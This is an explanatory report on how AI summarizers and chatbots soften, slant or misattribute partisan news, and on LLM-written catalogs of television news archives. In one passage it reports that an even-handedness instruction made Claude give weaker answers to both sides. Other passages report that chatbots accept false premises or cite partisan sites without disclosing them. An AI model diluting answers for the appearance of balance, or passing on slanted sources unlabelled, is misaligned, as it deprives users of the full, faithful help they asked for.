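### Training on human preferences

After a model has learned to imitate examples, developers usually train it further on comparisons in which people, or another model, picked the better of two answers. If the judges tend to pick calm and tidy answers, the model will learn that style and may use it for everything, including a summary of a furious radio host's show. Xia and colleagues suspect that the browsers' summaries reflect an impersonal style that language models generally adopt. In their audit, 78% of highly engaging articles got less engaging summaries.

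The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison by Krasitskii and colleagues, in which small models wrote more neutral summaries after preference training with either of two methods. Before this training, the sentiment scores of the summaries had a variance of 0.210. PPO, which trains a separate model to score summaries and then rewards the summarizer for high scores, cut the variance to between 0.073 and 0.184, depending on the settings. DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse summaries, cut it to between 0.141 and 0.168.

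Their explanation is less convincing than their result. They attribute 82% of the suppression of emotional words to a penalty for straying from the model's earlier version. But the table behind that figure seems to show how much of the penalty's own influence was negative. It also gives 58% for the reward and 75% for a third part of the training formula, so the three figures can't be shares of one total. In a companion study, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) put the penalty's share of the total at 62%. They also found a drift toward neutral in eight languages, using machine-translated texts.

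The choice of preference data can matter too. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) shows how two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on different preference data, summarized an article on food fads. One summary calls some of the fads "bonkers". The other, from the version trained on synthetic preferences, begins "The article discusses the latest food trends". This detached wording makes clear whose views these are, but it presents a verdict as a discussion, as Edge did with some arguments in the browser audit.

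A broader comparison of writing style also points to training as a possible cause. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base model, one not trained to follow instructions, came closest to human writing overall. Some texts by an instruction-trained model clustered at almost the same scores. The study tested style, though, and a model can write in a flat style without changing a source's stance.

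### Safety training against hostile language

Developers also train models to avoid insults, threats and slurs. A model with this training might avoid hostile words even when reporting someone else's.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) provides indirect evidence from an attempt to control summaries with steering vectors, which change a model's internal numbers while it writes. To make a vector for toxicity, the researchers ran 100 pairs of toxic and harmless texts through a model and averaged the difference in those numbers. Adding a multiple of this average while the model writes a summary should make the summary more toxic. They made similar vectors for sentiment, topic and readability.

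In a small Llama model, a steering strength of 1 raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.20, where zero is neutral, but toxicity stayed at zero. At strength 2, toxicity rose only to 0.10, and the quality of the text fell. Moderate steering combined with a prompt for toxic language did produce toxic summaries without the text breaking down completely, so the models were capable of writing them.

Braun and colleagues think safety training probably causes this resistance, but they didn't test versions of the models without it. They were also trying to add hostility to ordinary chats, news articles and scientific papers, whereas a model summarizing the bus-lane monologue would only have to keep hostility that is already there, which may be easier.

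### The model's own leanings

The political opinions a model states when asked might also affect its summaries. Liu and colleagues found that most language models shifted centrist articles to the left, while BRIO, an older summarizer, shifted them to the right.

The best test of this idea comes from a study of rewriting. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving each post's voice and meaning. Five classifiers scored every post before and after rewriting, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). If a mildly feminist post scored 0.6 and its rewrite scored 0.7, the shift would be 0.1. The main analysis left out rewrites that switched sides, since few users would publish them.

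The models still shifted opinions on most topics. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved posts toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the shift may come from a general tendency to make posts more positive.

The researchers then had the models give their own statements on each topic. The more favorable a model's statements were, the more it tended to shift posts in the topic's favor, with a correlation of 0.41. Stated opinions therefore account for only about 17% of the variation in the shifts. Atheism was an exception, because the models' statements about it were favorable but their edits made posts more hostile to it. A questionnaire about a model's opinions is a poor guide to how it will edit a text, and probably to how it will summarize one.

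Models can also pick up a slant from examples. Liu and colleagues showed ChatGPT an article with a reference summary before asking it for its own summary. If the reference summary was further right than the article, ChatGPT's was more likely to be too, and the same was true of reference summaries further left. Reference summaries often have a different political label from their articles, so training on them could teach models to change a writer's stance.

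### Product instructions

The evidence is clearest for one cause, a company's instructions to its model. On the social network X, the "Explain this post" feature uses the Grok model to supply context for a user's post. X publishes the instructions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could run them on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each. Every response contained three claims, and GPT-5.4 classified each of the 1,170 claims by the side it supported.

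For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half of the claims supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated the gap in support between the two sets of posts at 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

They then removed each of the four guidelines in turn. The third was to provide "truthful and based insights" ("based" is slang for unapologetically outspoken) and challenge mainstream narratives. Without it, the gap shrank by about 20 points and was no longer statistically significant. Removing any of the others did not have this effect. Because the posts and the model stayed the same, the guideline almost certainly caused most of the gap. The audit covers only one topic, though, and Grok was adding context to the posts, so the effect might be smaller or absent in a summary of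 them.

Similar instructions could explain why Edge softened right-leaning articles so much more than the other browsers did. Outsiders can't check this the same way because the browsers' instructions are not public.

Instructions to be fair can have side effects. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to make the case for and against 50 pairs of left- and right-coded subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They scored each model on sentiment consistency, which measures how similar the tone and framing are for the two subjects in a pair, and on helpfulness consistency, which, despite its name, is an average of how fully the model answers each request.

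Anthropic adds instructions on even-handedness to every conversation on Claude's website, but not to the version for software developers. Adding them to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its sentiment consistency from 39% to 51% but lowered its helpfulness from 64% to 52%. Claude treated the two sides more alike, but partly by giving both weaker answers. A summarizer with such instructions might treat a left-wing and a right-wing host equally by softening what both say.

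### Prompts that ask for the author's view

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to keep the author's stance. Liu and colleagues tried this with three language models on three collections of news. The share of summaries with the same political label as their article rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four. Llama 2 improved from 43% to 52% on BBC articles, while Vicuna fell from 53% to 46%. Those models date from 2023, and later ones follow instructions much better. Even so, the nine models that rewrote social media posts, which were more recent, shifted opinions they were told to preserve.

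The wording of the prompt affects how a model summarizes partisan text. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025), a paper on how articles portray people, includes a prompt that tells the model to "mirror the language and implicit bias" of the article and write a summary that feels like the original author's own work. These instructions should keep the model from softening the article, but they could lead it to endorse the author's claims instead of reporting them.

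Other prompts contain conflicting instructions. For summaries of several articles, Huang and colleagues tried a prompt that tells the model to use a neutral tone and also to preserve the original sentiment toward each person or organization. A model can do both only by describing hostility in neutral language, but the prompt doesn't include that instruction.

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies for several kinds of distortion. One was a prompt that warns the model not to omit any part of the text or change its sentiment. Another made negative words less likely as the model wrote. This makes sense for interviews whose summaries are gloomier than the originals, but it would make a summary of an angry column even milder.

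Specific help seems to work better than a general request. Examples are the lists of morally charged words that Liscio and colleagues supplied and the summarizing of parliamentary debates in stages. These methods require an extra classifier or several extra calls to the model. Neither study covers the models of late 2026.

### Steering toward the source's stance

Liu and colleagues built P3Sum, a summarizer that checks the political stance of its summary while generating it. P3Sum is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually refines the whole text, so a classifier can assess a draft of the full summary. With a chatbot's unfinished summary, a classifier would have only the beginning to assess. At each of 1,000 steps, P3Sum's classifier estimates whether the draft's stance is left, center or right. If the estimate differs from the article's label, the program adjusts the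 draft to make that label more likely.

The table shows how often the summary's label matched the article's.

| News collection | Best other system | P3Sum | P3Sum without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political news | 53.5% | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 48.7% | 55.3% | 39.5% |
| BBC | 53.2% | 54.8% | 52.4% |

The classifier helped P3Sum a great deal on two of the collections, but most of that gain made up for P3Sum's poor performance without it. The paper reports a relative improvement of up to 13.7% over other systems. In percentage points, the gain was 6.7 for CNN and the Daily Mail and less than 2 for the others. About 45% of P3Sum's summaries still had the wrong label.

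Even these gains may be overstated, because the same classifier guided the summaries and graded them. P3Sum could improve its score by producing summaries that the classifier misjudges, and this classifier gave implausible results for the BBC's one-sentence summaries.

The 1,000 steps also make P3Sum slow. Its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles shared fewer words with the reference summaries than BRIO's did, scoring 41 against 46 on a standard measure of overlap. The newest system in the comparison was Llama 2. Most current chatbots can't use the method directly because they don't generate text by diffusion.

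Steering vectors work on ordinary language models, and Braun and colleagues tested them on 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters. For large models, a prompt controlled the summary about as well as a vector, and combining the two gave the strongest control. But strong steering made the models invent facts to fit the requested sentiment, and even stronger steering made them repeat words. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which companies don't offer for most commercial chatbots. Braun and colleagues steered toward fixed targets, so they didn't test whether a vector could match a summary's tone to its source.

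Krasitskii and colleagues instead changed preference training by relaxing the penalty for emotional words. Standard preference training had cut the variance of sentiment from 0.210 to 0.121, and with the relaxed penalty it was between 0.158 and 0.167. They describe this as an 18–22% reduction in drift, although by these figures it restored 42–52% of the lost variance. Three human judges also found the summaries more expressive, and the summaries' overlap with reference summaries hardly changed. In the companion study, training took about 18 hours per model on high-end chips. Both studies used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to much larger ones.

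### Training for consistency

Phan and colleagues trained a model to treat left and right alike. They used about 1,000 prompts, and half were requests to explain how good or bad something is. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers for helpfulness.

The other half were open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each topic, Gemini first wrote one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and another with a right-wing slant. It then judged where the trained model's answer fell between them and how helpful it was. The reward was the product of a balance score and a helpfulness score, as in these examples:

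| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and informative | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted but informative | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Unusable | 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores makes it hard for the model to earn a high reward by hedging everything. The training raised Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 21% to 62% on sentiment consistency and from 52% to 95% on helpfulness. The best of the other models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47% and 88%. GPT-5.5 graded the final results, so the improvement doesn't depend on Gemini's grading alone. The trained model also came first with three other judges.

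The method needs few prompts and no human labels, but it relies on Gemini's slanted answers to define the middle. If Gemini exaggerates one side more than the other, the trained model will learn a skewed midpoint. Phan and colleagues tested larger commercial models only for comparison and trained none of them.

They didn't test summaries either, and the reward for open requests would be wrong for many summaries. A neutral account of Nancy Pelosi may be a good answer to a question about her, but a faithful summary of an attack on her has to make clear that it is an attack. The training also did nothing to stop models from volunteering the other side's view when the user had asked for only one side. Qwen did this in 39% of answers before training and 43% afterward. Phan and colleagues regard this as a matter of style, but in a summary of a one-sided source it would add a view that the source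 doesn't contain.

For summaries, the reward would have to depend on the source text. For example, a model could be given two versions of the bus-lane monologue that differ only in the mayor's party, and earn a high reward only if both summaries kept the accusation of lying at full strength.

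## Summaries as the index of news archives

Anyone who doubts a browser's summary can read the original article. Checking is harder in a television archive, because nobody can watch a million hours of recordings to find the few relevant minutes. Researchers search written descriptions of the recordings instead, and language models now write some of these. If a description leaves out an accusation, a search for that accusation may not return the broadcast, and the researcher won't know that anything is missing.

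### How a changed word hides a broadcast

A search engine builds an index that lists each word in the archive's text and the records that contain it. A keyword search looks up the query in this index, not in the recordings themselves. The Internet Archive's Television News Archive helped popularize searching closed captions, according to the GDELT Project's *What Google's Cloud Video AI Sees Watching Decade Of Television News*. Captions mostly contain the words spoken on air, but if an archive indexes only summaries, the query has to match the summarizer's words.

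The table below shows what an exact keyword search would find in three versions of the bus-lane monologue: the transcript, the faithful two-sentence summary, and the summary that kept only the cost, the lost trade and the faster buses.

| Search term | Transcript | Faithful summary | Summary without the accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| getaway car | Found | Missed | Missed |
| lied | Found | Missed | Missed |
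| recall | Found | Found | Missed |
| Mill Street | Found | Missed | Found |
| $40 million | Missed | Found | Found |

The host's sharpest insult is "getaway car," which likens the mayor's plan to a robbery. A two-sentence summary has no room for the phrase and can still be faithful, but a historian who relies on such summaries to find radio hosts portraying politicians as criminals would miss this broadcast.

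Some of these failures are easy to fix. Many search engines match different forms of a word, so a search for "lied" would find "lying" in the faithful summary. Transcript searches can fail too. The host says "forty million dollars", so a search for "$40 million" would miss his words, and a search for "corruption" would miss all three versions.

Semantic search matches texts by meaning instead of by identical words. It converts the query and each text into lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Anderson and Duran (2024), in *Responsible AI at the Vanderbilt Television News Archive*, give the example of a search for "space shuttle" that finds a news segment mentioning only "Challenger". This kind of search would probably connect "called the mayor a liar" with "accuses the mayor of lying", but it can't find an accusation that the summary omits.

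### The largest catalog

The largest known case is a catalog of the Television News Archive's captioned broadcasts, which span parts of the past 25 years. The GDELT Project's *A First Glimpse At Cataloging 12M Stories Across 1.4M Hours* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read the captions of 1.37 million broadcasts, or 1.4 million hours of television. The model identified 12.7 million stories in 50.7 million clips. This cost $42,900, or about three cents per broadcast. Anderson and Duran estimate that a trained person needs six to eight hours to describe one hour of news, so people would need at least 8 million hours to do the same job.

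GDELT's catalog is meant to let journalists find every story on a subject without guessing which words the broadcasters used. This is an improvement for someone who wants all the coverage of tariffs, for example. The captions still exist, but the danger is that researchers may search only the catalog.

The GDELT Project's *Building A Story Index Of A Decade Of TV Evening News* includes the full prompt for a smaller catalog of 14,749 broadcasts. Gemini receives the numbered captions with the advertisements removed. For each story, it writes a title, a few sentences of description, 20 keywords, a list of people and places, the ten strongest emotions, and short accounts of the framing and narrative structure. It also lists the numbers of the story's caption lines. In one sample entry, 105 caption lines about a measles outbreak become a 72-word description.

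The prompt has no instruction to include quotations or to name whoever makes an accusation, though some entries do. One records that Democrats accused Attorney General William Barr of bias and threatened him with subpoenas. But that entry summarizes a network evening newscast, where a reporter had probably already put the accusation in neutral terms.

The list of emotions could preserve anger that the description loses, but the prompt requires ten emotions for every story. Even a story about a snowstorm gets ten, including "readiness" and "vigilance". Five of the 11 stories in the sample broadcast have anger on their lists. The prompt also specifies emotions that a story "evokes", so the list doesn't distinguish an angry speaker from a calm report that might anger viewers. A historian therefore couldn't use it to count angry broadcasts.

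Many researchers depend entirely on a model's text for foreign broadcasts. In January 2026, the GDELT Project's *A Transformative New Chapter* announced that Gemini had translated more than 2.4 million non-English broadcasts into English. A month later, its *Reaching Nearly 3M Global TV News Broadcasts Totaling 6B Seconds* put the total at about 3 million and the cost at $74,634. Another program had first turned the speech into text, so an English search can find an insult only if both speech recognition and translation preserve it. Any change of tone in the translation, such as those GDELT described in older models, also changes what people can search for.

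The GDELT Project's *Using Gemini To Catalog A Year Of Ukraine TV News Coverage* (2025) comes closest to an archive of inflammatory media. It describes a catalog of 345,308 stories from eight Russian, Belarusian, Iranian and Ukrainian channels. Gemini read the transcripts in their original languages and wrote the descriptions in English. A user who doesn't know Russian can open the recording of a Russian talk show but can't tell whether the description has toned it down.

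An Internet Archive system can lose material before the model starts writing. *Utilizing Large Language Models for Semantic Search and Summarization* (Alam, Graham and colleagues, 2024) outlines a process that splits a channel's translated transcripts into chunks, groups similar chunks and takes a sample for the model to summarize. If the sample leaves out a chunk containing an insult, the summary can't include that insult, however good the model is.

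### What the links and quality checks cover

Each story in the evening news catalog links to its clips on the Internet Archive's website, with start and end times calculated from the caption lines. A researcher who distrusts a description can watch the original within seconds. This is a strong protection against distortion, but only for entries that the search returns, so someone who searches for "getaway car" and gets no results has no link to follow.

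GDELT warns that the catalog may contain "incorrect, hallucinated or entirely fabricated" stories. The main published check, the GDELT Project's *Story Segmentation Of TV News*, compared story lists from three versions of Gemini with lists that people at Vanderbilt University made by hand for five CBS Evening News broadcasts from February 2025. All three versions found every story on Vanderbilt's lists, and Gemini also listed a bird flu report that was not on them.

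That is a good result for finding stories, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are right. In one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the large catalog, expands DOGE as the "Department of Government Operations and Spending" instead of the Department of Government Efficiency. The entry still counted as a match because Gemini had found the right story, but a search for the department's full name would miss it. The test also included no talk shows or partisan channels, where changes of tone would matter most.

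In a follow-up post, GDELT added clip links for the same five broadcasts. It noted that people type live captions 5 to 10 seconds behind the speech, so the links can be off by up to 10 seconds. An error of that size matters little for a long report but could cut off a short remark.

GDELT says that in several months of testing, its prompts and system design reduced hallucinations in the translations "below measurable levels", but it gives no figures and doesn't describe the tests. None of its published checks of the catalogs or translations measured whether Gemini softened what speakers said, so nobody seems to know how common softening is in these 12.7 million stories.

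Some research already relies on the model's text alone. In the GDELT Project's *Using Gemini To Explore The Narrative Undercurrents Of Television News At Scale* (2025), Gemini analyzed a month of evening news using the catalog's accounts of narrative structure instead of the transcripts. Patterns found this way may come from how Gemini describes the news rather than how broadcasters present it.

### Vanderbilt's mixture of abstracts and transcripts

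The Vanderbilt Television News Archive combines human summaries with transcripts of the newscasts. From 1973, its staff watched each evening newscast and wrote a short summary of every story. By 2018, only two people wrote summaries full time, and about 3,000 episodes still needed descriptions. The archive then turned to speech recognition, and in 2022 began transcribing 62,000 hours of news.

As of 2024, users could search titles, abstracts and transcripts together. For stories without an abstract, the archive used the first 500 characters of the transcript as the description. This method would preserve the host's exact words almost to the end of the bus-lane monologue, including the lie, the donor and the getaway car. But that monologue is very short, and a description of a ten-minute rant would contain only the opening.

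Copyright prevents Vanderbilt from showing the public full transcripts, but it can show abstracts because they describe the news in new words. Anderson and Duran therefore reject extractive summaries. They propose that language models write abstracts under the archive's traditional rules and that at least one expert review the results. Unless those rules preserve strong language, the archive would replace the host's words with a model's for legal as well as practical reasons.

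Scholars also treat catalog records as data. *Additional Data and Methodological Details*, an appendix to a study of network news from 1969 to 2024, describes calculating story lengths from times that Vanderbilt's staff typed in. Some of those times were wrong, so catalogs made by people can mislead researchers too.

### What a historian would conclude from the summaries

Suppose an archive had kept only the browser summaries from the audit by Xia and colleagues and discarded the 13,777 articles. A historian wants to know how angry and how partisan American political news was in 2024 and early 2025, and has GPT-5.2 label each summary, as the audit did. The answer depends on which browser the archive used:

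| Text in the archive | Angry | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning texts per right-leaning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 59.5% | 2,919 | 2,477 | 1.18 |
| Edge summaries | 20.2% | 2,182 | 1,292 | 1.69 |
| Chrome summaries | 33.3% | 2,294 | 2,133 | 1.08 |
| Comet summaries | 40.6% | 2,666 | 2,469 | 1.08 |

With Edge's summaries, the historian would conclude that one in five articles expressed anger, when about three in five did. Left-leaning articles would seem to outnumber right-leaning ones by 69% instead of 18%. The historian might infer that the press had a strong liberal slant, or that conservative outlets had mostly given up commentary. With Chrome's or Comet's summaries, there would seem to be almost as many right-leaning articles as left-leaning ones.

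The strongest views would be the hardest to find. GPT-5.2 rated 199 of the articles as very right-leaning, but only 30 of Edge's summaries.

Changing models could also create a false trend. If the archive had used Edge for one year and Chrome for the next, the share of angry texts would have risen from 20% to 33% even with no change in the news, and a historian might have looked for a political cause.

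Multiplying the results by a correction factor wouldn't solve the problem. There were 1.34 times as many left-leaning articles as left-leaning Edge summaries, but the factor for right-leaning articles was 1.92. The factors would probably differ for other topics and later versions of Edge. Shortening causes some of the loss of anger, and abstracts written by people might lose anger too, but the historian's count would still be wrong.

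### Measuring partisanship from full transcripts

In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (November 2026), Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used language models without relying on summaries. They analyzed 408,464 episodes from Fox News, MSNBC, CNN, ABC, CBS and NBC, broadcast between January 2013 and March 2025. They removed the advertisements and cut the full transcripts into 3.5 million segments of about 800 words, or roughly five minutes of speech.

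GPT-4o scored 86,131 of these segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Scoring every segment this way would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a smaller neural network to predict GPT-4o's scores and used it for the rest. The network received each segment as a list of 3,072 numbers representing its content. Converting a segment to numbers also compresses it, and could lose tone as a summary does.

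Unlike GDELT, the researchers checked whether it did. Three trained assistants scored 250 segments by hand. GPT-4o's scores and the network's each had a correlation of 0.92 with the assistants' average, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o also agreed with the assistants about as well as they agreed with one another. The main findings held when the researchers repeated the analysis on a random subset with four other models, including Grok and DeepSeek, which have different political reputations.

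Even with the original words, researchers need a suitable method. Scores from an older method that learned partisan phrases from speeches in Congress had a correlation of only 0.23 with the assistants' scores.

The study also measured inflammatory or derogatory language, which appeared in 34% of segments on Fox News, 18% on MSNBC and 10% on CNN. The neural network was less reliable on individual features like this than on the overall score, so the order of the channels is more certain than the exact percentages.

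Summaries could have hidden one of the study's main results, that Fox News supported its own side more often than it criticized the other, while MSNBC did the opposite. Fox News supported Republican views in 69.8% of segments and criticized Democratic views in 61.6%. MSNBC criticized Republican views in 52.5% and supported Democratic views in 39.3%. In the browser audit, summaries softened 41.2% of articles favorable to Republicans and 33.3% of those critical of Democrats. If summaries of Fox News lost support and criticism at those rates, both figures would fall to about 41% and the difference would disappear. For MSNBC, the same calculation would still leave criticism well ahead of support, at 41% to 26%.

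This is only a rough illustration, because the two studies define support and criticism differently, one covers television and the other articles, and the calculation ignores views that summaries add. But it shows how softening could erase a difference between channels as well as make them all seem calmer.

### Safeguards for archives

The most important safeguard is to keep the recording and a transcript in the original language and show them beside any translation or summary. Simon Willison describes how VERDAD, a tool for reviewing claims on the radio, gives reviewers the Spanish transcript, the English translation and a button that plays the audio from the relevant moment. A reviewer who speaks Spanish can check a suspicious phrase immediately.

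Archives should also index both the original words and the model's description, and show which of them matched the query. A search for "getaway car" would match the original, and the description could add subject terms the host never used, such as "corruption". Storage is not an obstacle, since the captions for all 1.4 million hours in GDELT's catalog total 104 billion characters, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Copyright may stop an archive from displaying a transcript, but Vanderbilt's practice shows that users can still search one.

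An archive should record the model, the prompt, the date and the input text for each entry. GDELT does much of this. It has published the prompt for its evening news catalog, and Gemini's raw output includes the model's name. However, that name is just "gemini-2.5-flash", while the test against Vanderbilt's lists specified a release labeled 05-20. The exact release matters because an update can change the tone of new entries. If an archive later runs a better model on the same broadcasts, it should keep the old entries so that others can check research based on them.

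A catalog entry could also quote the speaker's strongest sentence from the transcript. Software can confirm that the quotation is exact, and a single sentence is much shorter than the 500 characters Vanderbilt already displays. For the bus-lane monologue, the entry might then preserve "she lied to them" even if its description said the host had questioned the mayor's openness.

Even with these measures, an archive would need people to compare a random sample of entries with the recordings to find out how much its descriptions soften the originals. About 400 entries would be enough to estimate the share of softened descriptions to within 5 percentage points, but comparing left and right would require that many from each side. The archive would have to repeat the check whenever it changed models.

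Anderson and Duran recommend telling users when an archive changes how it describes its collection. A note with the date the archive switched models would help a historian recognize that a sudden rise in anger might have come from the catalog.

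## Summaries in search and chatbots, and their effects on readers

An answer from a chatbot or search engine usually combines several pages that the system chose itself, whereas a catalog entry or browser summary describes a single broadcast or page. Because the answer is written in one voice, a claim that started with a talk-show host or a campaign can look like common knowledge. In tests from 2026, chatbots were fairly good at rejecting foreign propaganda, but they often cited partisan websites without identifying them as partisan. Researchers know much less about how such answers affect readers.

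### How a partisan origin disappears

To answer a question about current events, a chatbot runs one or more web searches, reads some of the results, selects a few and writes an answer from those. Any of these steps can separate a claim from its source.

Suppose someone asks whether the bus lanes are hurting Mill Street. The search finds a transcript of the host's monologue, a city report on bus speeds, and an article in the Mill Street Courier, a website that the recall campaign secretly runs. The Courier took its figure for lost trade from the host. (The Courier and the city report are as fictional as the monologue.) The answer might read:

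> Local media report that Mill Street shops have lost a third of their trade, although the city says that buses run faster.

The cited pages support every part of this sentence, but the phrase "local media" makes a radio host and a campaign look like two news outlets that reached the same figure independently. The reader can't tell that the number came from one man, or that both sources want the mayor out of office. Checking the sources wouldn't reveal this either, because the Courier doesn't disclose who runs it.

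The sources also depend heavily on which chatbot a person uses. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November midterms. When two models answered the same question on the same day, they usually shared less than 10% of their sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude hardly ever cited either and relied mostly on news. It searched for polls in 30% of its answers but for the candidates' positions in only 6%. Grok cited the New York Times more than any other news outlet, so a model's political reputation does not reliably predict which sources it cites.

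Stored memories about a user can also change which sources a system cites. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested this effect in six models. Memories that the user preferred certain outlets, was a Republican or distrusted the media changed which outlets the models cited, while a memory about houseplants had no detectable effect. Some of the shifts were 35 to 37 percentage points larger than with the houseplant memory. Two people could therefore ask the same question and unknowingly get answers based on outlets with different politics.

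### Partisan sites that look like local news

Some political groups publish sites that look like small-town newspapers, so their partisanship is less obvious than a campaign website's. *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, checked 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots and found that 81 (48.2%) cited at least one such site. Only one of those 81 answers identified a cited site as partisan, while the others gave readers the publication's name but not who was behind it.

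NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it benefits from evidence that chatbots need them. That doesn't make its count wrong, since anyone can check a citation. But the percentage depends on the choice of questions, and it would be lower for races that these sites don't cover. It also doesn't measure how often the answers repeated a site's slant, because a chatbot may cite a partisan page for a harmless fact such as a candidate's age.

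NPR found a similar problem a month later. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT used such sites in its answers about key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network of sites in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. The network included ten sites that each promoted one Democrat in a competitive race. NPR could not find out who ran them.

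One of these sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in his Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first, described his published plan as the most detailed and cited the Beacon. That description may be correct, because if a site publishes only one candidate's policies, his plans will probably be the most detailed ones available online. The site can therefore tilt a comparison without publishing anything false, and a faithful summary of it can pass on the advantage.

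The difference between ChatGPT and Google's products suggests that companies can reduce this problem by changing which pages they retrieve and trust. Better wording alone wouldn't solve it, because a model can't attribute a claim to a campaign if neither its training data nor the pages it retrieves mention the campaign.

### False claims in chatbots and search summaries

Chatbots did better with propaganda from foreign governments. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" (Russia had shelled it.) In July 2026 they put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

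NPR then checked whether each AI answer challenged the false story at the start, accurately analyzed the claim or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. Answers that did all three counted as debunks, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories.

NPR compared AI tools with ordinary search results only on how often they failed to challenge the false story at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often, although they too debunked most of the stories overall. Google's summaries usually succeeded, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

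The standard for search engines was generous, since a results page passed if even one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, whether or not the user clicked on it. This makes the chatbots' lead more impressive, but the search summaries might have compared better under a stricter test. The result for Bing is also uncertain because its summaries appeared for fewer than half of the 30 questions. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links.

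Some of the answers show how much attribution matters. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, which tells readers where the claim started and why to doubt it. Meta AI, by contrast, credited a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, and pro-Russian sites had spread it. Meta AI did not warn that it could find no official confirmation until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

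The chatbots' success with foreign propaganda is consistent with their poor record with partisan local sites, because the tests measured different things. NPR checked whether an answer rejected a false claim, while NewsGuard checked whether it disclosed a source's politics. The supply of good information probably differs as well. NPR cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Fact-checkers follow Russian claims about the war closely, but a House race may get little coverage beyond what the campaigns publish.

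### Accuracy on everyday news

Chatbots can be very accurate on less contested news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from each day's BBC News stories in six languages and covered details such as a date, a figure or the wording of a quotation. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, answered 69.0% correctly.

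These scores are probably higher than users would see. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 11–13% for the best systems and 16–17% on average. The BBC is also easy to find on the web, unlike many local papers and talk shows. In Hindi, where the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, multiple-choice accuracy was only 79%.

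More than 70% of the errors happened because the model found the wrong page or no relevant page. Once it had a correct source, it nearly always extracted the right answer. But with partisan material, a model can copy the host's figure of a third correctly and still fail to mention that it is his figure. A question about the number alone wouldn't detect that omission.

Models were much less accurate when a question contained a small error. The researchers altered details of real events, as a user with an imperfect memory might. Models that had answered 88–96% of the normal questions correctly answered 19–70% of the altered ones correctly, and the worst model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The chatbots NPR tested were better at rejecting false premises, but they were newer versions, and NPR used well-known propaganda that NewsGuard had already investigated.

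This weakness can mislead people who only half remember an angry broadcast. A listener might ask, "Why did the mayor admit lying to the shopkeepers?" when the host had only accused her of lying. A chatbot that accepts the premise would treat the host's accusation as something the mayor had admitted.

Election answers did much worse in another test. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on a range of topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and that 90% failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources.

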